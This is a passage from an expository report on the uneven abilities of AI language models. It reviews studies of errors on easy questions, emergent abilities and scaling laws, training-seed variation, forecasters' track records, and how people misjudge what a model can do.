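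With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the scores, and the example can't show whether Gemini became smoother in general. The maths test also leaves little room for higher scores. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, so its J would be 0.47 despite making no mistakes. J also depends on the baseline group, which consists of experts for mathematics but not for the puzzles. If ordinary adults were the baseline for both, the two models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration and leave proper measurement to later work.

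A full index would need a principled list of tasks. Theories of human cognition identify ten to twenty broad abilities, which are easy to chart, but the chart may not show a gap within a single ability. Lists of job skills are closer to what people delegate, but one European list has about 14,000 entries, which makes it harder to chart.

J measures the spread of a profile, not its level. A system equally far above people at everything would have J = 0, and so would one equally far below. A system with a high J can still be predictable if its weaknesses are known. The table shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak at visual puzzles, for example, so users can avoid giving it those. Unpredictability comes from gaps that nobody has measured, including gaps within a single test, because J uses only the test's average.

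### Errors at every level of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined the results behind average scores. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the BLOOM project. The tasks were sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a conference timetable. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways.

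They also scored every question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people whom others would expect to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling the sixteen letters of "acknowledgements" scores 97. If models were like people, they should make almost no errors below some level of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues found that models generally did worse as questions became harder for people, but still failed at some of the easiest questions, a mismatch they call difficulty discordance. Newer models still had this problem. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level. GPT-4 came close to being an exception on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Human supervision did not make up for the failures, because the participants who checked the answers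 often missed the errors.

These results are now dated. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, and noted that such models might behave differently.

### What later models get wrong

Errors on easy questions are hard to measure because the tests themselves contain mistakes. When a model scores 95% on primary-school arithmetic, the other 5% may be due to errors in the test. To check this, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples from fifteen popular benchmarks. They gave every question to several models, inspected by hand each one that any model got wrong, and corrected the answer or removed the question if it was faulty.

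Many of the supposed failures disappeared. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the average fell from 18.8 errors per model to 4.3. Estimates of how many of the original questions are flawed vary widely. Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of 300 questions (about 9%) from GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 42% of GSM8K questions invalid. The reviewers probably applied different criteria.

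The models still made real errors on the cleaned question sets. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 24 models, made no errors on ten of the fifteen sets but missed 5 of 195 questions about what a pronoun refers to. In one of these questions, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models, including some built for reasoning, failed to work out whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee.

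Some failures followed strange patterns. Three models almost always named the first event when asked which of two events had happened second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes calculated correctly that a school needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 even though 737 is already a whole number. It made this error about 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. Knowing this would help a forecaster predict the error, but few people would think to check whether the answer is prime.

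Such cases were still turning up in much stronger models in 2026. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measures a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it gets every case right. Without written reasoning or tools, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126, a total of 15,876 products, but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. It also misjudged whether 11000 contains an even number of ones, and it accepted a string of eleven brackets as balanced, although an odd number of brackets can't be.

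An agent with a calculator would avoid the multiplication error if it used the calculator. Reasoning didn't reliably prevent the bracket error, which the version of GPT-5.2 that thinks before answering also made often. The horizon also depends on the wording of the prompt. One small model was reliable up to 15 with one prompt but only up to 12 with another, so Sato advises people in safety-critical work to test several prompts and trust the lowest result.

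*BrainBench* (2026) has 100 questions that its designers meant to be trivial for people. Eight Claude and GPT models all got ten questions right every time and another three wrong every time. Some questions from the two groups used the same type of trap, so knowing the type wasn't enough to predict the result. The designers did not formally test the questions on people, so "trivial" is their own judgement.

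The widest gap in these studies is in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 kinds of task that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items. GPT-5.5 solved nine items, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the model behind the Jacobian counterexample, solved three. Agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code scored higher, from 24.7% to 50.6%, but they often failed to notice when the code produced wrong results. Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks to isolate one ability they suspected was missing, so the scores show how large this gap is but not how often it would affect users.

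### Evidence that models and people find the same things hard

Within one familiar kind of problem, a person's sense of what is hard can be quite a good predictor of where models fail, although the worst surprises above come from tasks that people barely regard as problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between the share of models and the share of people who solved each of 160 reasoning problems. People were right only 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, compared with 84.6% on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved.

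Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is another argument that their abilities are even across tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of leading models.

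But this concerns how models compare with each other, whereas jaggedness concerns how they compare with people. Suppose every model is excellent at algebra and terrible at following ropes, and the better models are slightly better at both. A single factor would then explain nearly all the variation between models, yet every model would be extremely jagged. Popular benchmarks also overlap in what they measure, so they won't reveal a shared weakness in something they don't test. A single factor also doesn't capture every difference between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which predicts scores well from a single number per model, mentions that Claude models tended to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

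### Why ability is uneven

One proposed cause is that models do best on what they have seen most often in training. Sato tested this on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, by comparing their accuracy in multiplication with frequency statistics from a large collection of web text. The correlation was weak for the smallest model (0.27) and close to zero for the largest (0.04). The errors also differed. A small model answered 1 × 21 with 42, perhaps confusing it with 2 × 21, while a much larger one was off by 20 on 34 × 29, as a person might be after a mistake in carrying a digit. At least for multiplication, frequency therefore seems to explain some of the unevenness in small models but very little in large ones.

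A shortage of training data may matter more for pictures. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six Gemini models the same kind of algebra in two forms, one describing balanced scales in words and the other showing them in images. Over successive versions, the models quickly approached mastery of the written form but improved much more slowly on the pictures. The mathematics was equivalent, so the difference must lie largely in how the models handle images. The researchers suggest that the cause is either the models' architecture or too little visual training material, but their results don't distinguish between the two.

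Training on checkable rewards may also make ability uneven. Developers let a model practise on problems whose answers a program can verify, such as sums or code with tests, and reinforce whatever succeeds. No program can verify whether someone has read an interview correctly, so this training could improve some abilities more than others. Morris and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility. Some results on the cleaned benchmarks fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained heavily in this way, made 2 errors on 268 high-school maths questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 21. On the pronoun questions, R1 made 7 errors and Claude made 3. But these models differ in many other ways, and a proper test would compare one model before and after the training.

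Zhou and colleagues suspect a related effect in older models. Developers wanted higher benchmark scores, which a model can achieve by answering more hard questions without becoming reliable on easy ones. Larger collections of training text also tended to include more difficult examples.

The way software splits text may explain another group of errors. A language model receives text as tokens, often several letters long, so "strawberry" may arrive as two or three pieces. That would make it hard to count the r's, a famous failure that Vendrow and colleagues mention. It might also contribute to errors with anagrams and brackets, though brackets also require a running count, which is easy to lose without written working. Testing the same model on the same characters with and without spaces between them would help to separate these explanations. Tokens can't explain errors of interpretation,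 such as when a model answers that the pen, rather than the coffee, got full of ink.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies the origin of uneven ability using a small network and an artificial task whose steps are all known. To predict the next board of numbers, the network needs one of the sums on the current board and a memory of earlier boards. Learning to predict gave the network only a patchy grasp of the sums, and the gaps explained part of its prediction errors. A network can therefore learn an advanced skill without fully learning the simple one beneath it, though people assume an accountant could not. Whether large language models learn this way is still unknown.

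### Is the unevenness shrinking?

The investment firm Insight Partners, summarizing the views of Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, argues that the unevenness is shrinking. It says that tasks that reliably exposed AI's weaknesses a year earlier no longer do, and that the remaining failures are more technical and debatable. The fall in Gemini's J also suggests this, but it is based on only two tasks. The writer Tomas Pueyo argues instead that a model could stay relatively bad at something and still become better at it than any person, because AI ability is growing fast while human ability is more or less fixed.

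Mollick himself disputes Pueyo's picture in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* (December 2025). Models don't permanently learn from new tasks as people do, and he thinks this may be harder to fix than researchers expect. He also argues that a small weakness can hold up a whole job. In one project, GPT-4.1 helped reproduce twelve medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take about twelve person-years. It could not email the original researchers for unpublished data, which caused less than 1% of the errors but meant a person still had to be involved.

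Gans gives a reason why users may notice less improvement than the averages imply. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) explains that his argument uses the inspection paradox. For example, if the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes, the average gap is 10 minutes. But a passenger who arrives at random lands in a long gap three times out of four, so the average gap that passengers experience is 12.5 minutes. Similarly, people run into a model's errors in the wide gaps between the things it does well, and greater scale does not remove this effect.

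Users' impressions are a poor measure of whether models are getting better or worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet people rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end. They also became harsher towards pairs of models that had not changed.

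BCG, whose consultants took part in the 2023 experiment, says it is an open question whether more computing power and data will close the gaps or whether the gaps are inherent in how language models learn. The evidence so far suggests that individual gaps do close, often quickly once a laboratory concentrates on them, but the gains are uneven and new tests keep finding tasks that people do easily and leading models can't. Mollick expects progress to continue in sudden jumps, as when better image generation removed an obstacle to making presentation slides. Even a welcome jump creates a problem for someone who delegates work, because last year's list of what the agent can't do is out of date and nobody yet knows what its new limits are.

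## Abilities that appear unforeseen in new models

Before training a model, developers can usually forecast how well it will predict text, but they often can't say whether it will be able to do a particular job. People who delegate work to a new model can therefore learn little from its developers about its limits before it arrives.

### What developers can forecast

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its developers measure its error with a number called the loss. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The overall loss is the average across a large body of text.

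A scaling law is a formula that predicts this average from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

Loss = ε + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. ε is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became, because text is never fully predictable. Developers estimate the constants from small models, then use the formula to predict the loss of a large one.

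These forecasts can be very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted such a formula to small models of particle-physics data, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit. The largest error in the predicted loss was 0.66%. However, Lourie and colleagues found that no law was visible when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each model size, while 256 combinations gave an accurate one.

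An accurate forecast of the loss is little help in predicting performance on any one task, because the loss is an average over all the tokens in the text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model learns arithmetic, raising the probability it gives to the right answer from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but the average loss falls by less than 0.00005, which is too little for anyone to notice.

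The loss is still informative when models share training data. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that such models have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. But this finding doesn't show what those abilities are. When the training data differ, the loss is a poor guide even to which model is better. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text and compared the ranking with the models' scores on six hard benchmarks. The average correlation was only 0.36.

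### The claim of emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, some abilities seemed to appear without warning as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance stays close to guessing until the model reaches a certain size, then rises steeply. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extending the trend from smaller models.

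One example was arithmetic with small numbers, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did not show a similar jump until 68 billion, so the threshold depended on the model family as well as the task.

Another example was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing, so the GPT-3 developers had misjudged what was missing and when the ability would appear.

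"Emergence" also has other meanings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes sharp improvements with scale from abilities that a model was not specifically trained for, and from internal "world models" that form while it learns to predict text. Only the first meaning implies sudden jumps. An ability that nobody trained for may improve gradually and be easy to forecast once someone has noticed it.

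### Does the metric create the jump?

The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is pⁿ. For ten tokens:

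| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

On a 100-question test where every answer must have ten correct tokens, a model that gets half of its tokens right has about a 91% chance of scoring zero. A researcher would probably conclude that it lacks the ability. Larger models that improve steadily, token by token, would seem to acquire the ability suddenly.

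Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3 models and two kinds of arithmetic problem to test whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on problems with longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models were sometimes right.

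They then examined the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% occurred under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks only if the model rates the correct option highest. This count alone doesn't prove that every jump would disappear under another rule, but the jumps they checked for LaMDA, whose outputs were public, disappeared under the Brier score.

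Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might disguise gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss improved while accuracy was still close to chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also involves a threshold. On a question with two options, if the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1.

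However, a jump caused by the metric still matters to someone who delegates work, because a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* criticizes exact match for treating a sum that is wrong by one digit as harshly as one that is wrong by a billion digits. That is a good reason to use another metric when studying how models learn, but a customer who needs the correct total is just as strict. When per-token accuracy rises from 0.9 to 0.99, an agent goes from usually failing at the job to usually succeeding.

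The reply offers a better way to forecast the jump, which is to measure per-token accuracy in small models, extend the trend, and calculate the chance that the whole answer is correct. But long answers magnify small forecasting errors. With 100 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.98 gives a 13% chance of a correct answer, 0.99 gives 37%, and 0.999 gives 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, so this calculation is only approximate. Even a smooth trend may therefore not give a useful forecast of when the agent will be ready.

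### Predicting task scores from scale

Later researchers tried to forecast task scores directly, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along the smooth line that the usual method assumes. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

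The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one research group's models improved along a clean line while another's improved and then got worse, although both groups had used some of the same training data. Their setups differed in, for example, the number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data seemed better. A developer who sees a clean trend in someone else's results can't count on finding it in their own.

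Researchers at Apple had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They found that accuracy Q on twelve popular benchmarks follows

−log Q = A/C^α

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For instance, if accuracy rises from 30% to 40% when computation grows tenfold, the formula predicts about 50% after another tenfold increase. (On multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores for guessing.) When they forecast models with up to 6.7 times more computation than those in the fit, the average error was 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on the school maths problems in GSM8K.

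The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method constant, used well-known benchmarks and did not extrapolate very far. They also left out models that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because low scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore forecast how an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when a model will acquire one that no smaller model has shown.

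Some benchmarks give no useful signal at small scale. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, was only 50.8% even at the largest training budget. Guessing would score 50%. With larger models, Krajewski and colleagues forecast scores on the same benchmark to within 1.2 points.

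### Training the same model twice

Every training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with the same average score but different abilities.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size in which the loss had suddenly spiked. Individual answers were much less consistent. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, this means that two runs would give the same answer only about 63% of the time.

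Larger models can also have stable average scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But further training on a narrower task may be less stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed of such training moved scores about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of test questions. A developer who compares one run of each method could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

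Variation between training runs is most striking for abilities that seem to emerge. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes the models split into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer sums and those that had not. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A developer who trained one model at each size would see a sudden breakthrough at a size that depended on luck.

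The researchers found a similar split in a real language model, the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reset its last layers in 80 random ways and trained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. One group scored close to zero because its models never learned to give a valid option, while the other did at least as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned to give a valid option in every run. The split in the smaller model remained when the researchers measured loss on the questions instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule doesn't fully explain it.

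This variation between seeds limits how accurate any forecast made before training can be. If 40% of seeds produce a model with the ability, the best forecast is 0.4, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A better scaling law can't improve on that score, though evidence from early in the training run might.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, suggest what happens inside a model when an ability appears. They used the same family of small models as van der Wal and colleagues and tracked when each one learned to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it at different points in training. The ability appeared when the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, settled into particular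 patterns. Copying some of these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared gave that version most of the ability.

The largest of these models has 410 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Nobody trains a leading model dozens of times to see how often an ability appears. Larger models learned the abilities in these studies more reliably, so chance may matter little for skills that a leading model can easily learn. It could still matter for the hardest skills, which interest people most.

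### Detecting an ability early

Some researchers look for signs of an ability before it shows up in test scores. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a method that gives small models extra training on a task, so that the ability appears in models that would otherwise be too weak. The researchers measure how far the threshold for the ability to appear moves with different amounts of extra training, then estimate where it would lie with almost none.

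Patel and colleagues showed a model an expert's written solution and measured how well the model predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial steps once it has seen the ones before them. Combining several such measures raised the correlation with benchmark scores from 0.36 to 0.81. The researchers also forecast a model's later accuracy from early in its training, across an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

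Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts an ability by looking for an internal change that precedes it. In 30 small models with identical settings, the formation of a component that attends to the previous token predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated patterns, with a correlation of 0.977. The warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance. In an artificial language that Howe built so that the component was useful for something else, its formation gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Requiring a second sign removed the false alarms.

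All three methods require someone to name the ability first. Patel and colleagues' method requires expert solutions, and Howe's also requires an understanding of the mechanism, which researchers have for only a few simple skills. The methods can help a developer who is worried about a particular ability, but they won't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

### When larger models do worse

A new model may also be worse than its predecessor at something. When performance falls as models grow, researchers call it inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains a well-known example, hindsight neglect, in which the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, based on the odds. A bet with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $50 loses $35 on average, so it was a bad bet even if the person won.

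The prompt first shows the model several solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. The labels are correct, but they also fit the simpler, wrong rule of judging a bet by its result. Small models answered roughly at random. Models trained with more than about 10²² arithmetic operations did worse than chance, possibly because they were better at picking up the misleading pattern.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The researchers selected these problems because large models did worse on them, and the problems made up only 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. When asked for short answers, the large models did better than the small ones. They were therefore able to solve many of these problems, but their usual way of answering lowered their scores.

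*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a smaller vision-language model beat a larger one on a particular type of question. When the researchers asked both models to reason step by step, the larger model took the lead in 101 cases but still trailed clearly in 96. The problems occurred mostly in areas such as comparing the positions of objects across several images. The study covers only models whose parameters are public, so it can't show how common such reversals are in leading commercial systems.

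Chance can also cause a decline. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges in which larger models had lower average accuracy because fewer training runs succeeded, although the successful models kept improving. Whatever the cause, people who upgrade an agent can't assume that the new version will do every job the old one did.

### How forecasters have fared

People who forecast AI progress have often been surprised. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that most experts had not expected the progress in language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the following 18 months of progress, up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated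 it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
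| AI solves a major open maths problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both tests. He gives two reasons for his early errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when on a steady exponential trend it is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

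Other forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario of rapid AI progress, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

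The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions about AI and other global risks, and found them about equally accurate. People also tend to be overconfident. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers questions about future AI and had them give ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answers. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that at most half could be right, whatever happened.

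In most of these errors, the forecasters knew which ability they were asking about but got the date or the score wrong. Such errors are fairly easy to correct if they are consistent. Todd suggests, for example, that when AI leaders predicted something within six months, people could have done well by expecting it in six to 18 months.

Errors about which ability will arrive are harder to correct than errors about pace. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open maths problem by December 2027, a forecast that scores 0.86 on the Brier scale, close to the worst possible. He was partly wrong about pace, since he didn't expect models to master FrontierMath so soon. But he also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A better estimate of the overall pace would not have fixed this second error, because he had misjudged how the two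 abilities were related.

Forecasting tournaments probably understate this second kind of error, because they can only score questions that somebody thought to ask. This kind of error also matters more to someone delegating a particular job. An office could have a perfect forecast of the average score, or of the length of task that agents can complete, and still not know whether the next model will read its scanned invoices correctly.

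### Abilities discovered after release

People can discover unexpected abilities in a model long after its training has finished. GPT-3 dates from 2020, but Wei and colleagues credit work from 2022 with showing that it could reason better when prompted to work through a problem step by step. This improvement required a new prompt but no change to the model's parameters.

Tests can easily miss such hidden abilities. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent ability may look exactly like a missing one if researchers compare only what models do, since extra training can improve the scores in both cases. The difference matters because bringing out a latent ability may take only a little data and computing power, so people with few resources could do it, while teaching a model something new usually takes more.

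Additional software can also extend what a released model can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It matched superforecasters on a benchmark of real-world questions. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems. An earlier post, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, put the gap at nine months. By these estimates, testing only the plain model would miss about six to nine months of progress.

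Sometimes a model can do a task that seemed beyond it if it is allowed more attempts. If a model solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. The task then becomes practical if a program can recognise a correct solution. Krajewski and colleagues found that, on one programming benchmark, the gain from repeated attempts follows a regular pattern that they could forecast to within about 3 points on average.

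A list of jobs an agent can't do may go out of date even if the model stays the same. A company that gives its agent a search tool or new instructions has reason to retest it, including on jobs it used to fail.

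## Who can tell in advance whether a task will succeed

People rarely have time to retest an agent before giving it a job, so they rely on a forecast. The person can judge from experience, the model can estimate its own chances, or a separate program can predict success from the model's past results. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on short questions and coding tasks.

### What people infer from a few answers

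Most users see a model answer a few questions and then guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects such as law, business, mathematics and logic.

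For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions followed patterns that BERT, a small language model, could learn. BERT's predictions suggest that people react more strongly to failures. A wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

Many of these inferences would have been sensible about a person but were wrong about the model. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question about household spending but failed a basic sum. It also worked out which position one football player held after several swaps but failed an almost identical question about a teammate. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

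Vafa and colleagues also tested how well such beliefs would guide a user's choices. They used BERT's predictions as the user's beliefs about eight models and scored each pair of questions as follows:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability the user assigns to a correct answer, and α is the weight on the model's mistakes. A user should hand over a question only if b is at least α/(1 + α). The threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The table shows average scores for three of the models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

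| Confidence the user needs | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models for users who needed 50% or 90% confidence, and the worst for users who needed 99%. It could answer more questions than the smaller models, but its successes made users too confident about questions it would get wrong. The gap at 99% is small, and the users' beliefs are predictions of what people would think after seeing a single answer. The result is therefore better evidence that a capable model can mislead a cautious user than of how often this happens.

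*Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) traces such errors to people projecting human difficulty onto AI. People expect a model to do well on tasks they find easy, which distorts both their beliefs about it and their decisions to use it. People also seem to understand one another better than they understand AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average predictions of other people's choices were substantially more accurate than their predictions of an AI model's choices. That experiment concerned preferences, though, not whether the model could do a job.

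*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 participants worked with a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures. Its answers were scripted to give it a fixed accuracy on each task. Participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If their estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable with real models, since those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but it becomes a problem when a model is good at grammar and poor at planning trips.

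Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. Suppose a user expects 80% accuracy, as firmly as if they had already seen eight successes and two failures. The assistant then gets four of the next ten jobs right. Bayes' rule combines the two records into 12 successes out of 20, or 60%. A user who revises half as far ends at 70%. Biswas and colleagues found that participants' decisions to rely on the assistant depended mainly on these beliefs, so a user who is slow to revise them will keep delegating for too long.

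### Wrong answers that people accept

Experience improves a person's forecasts only if they notice the failures. In the 2024 study of 32 models described earlier, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers. The participants mistook wrong answers for right ones roughly 10% to 40% of the time, on both easy and hard questions.

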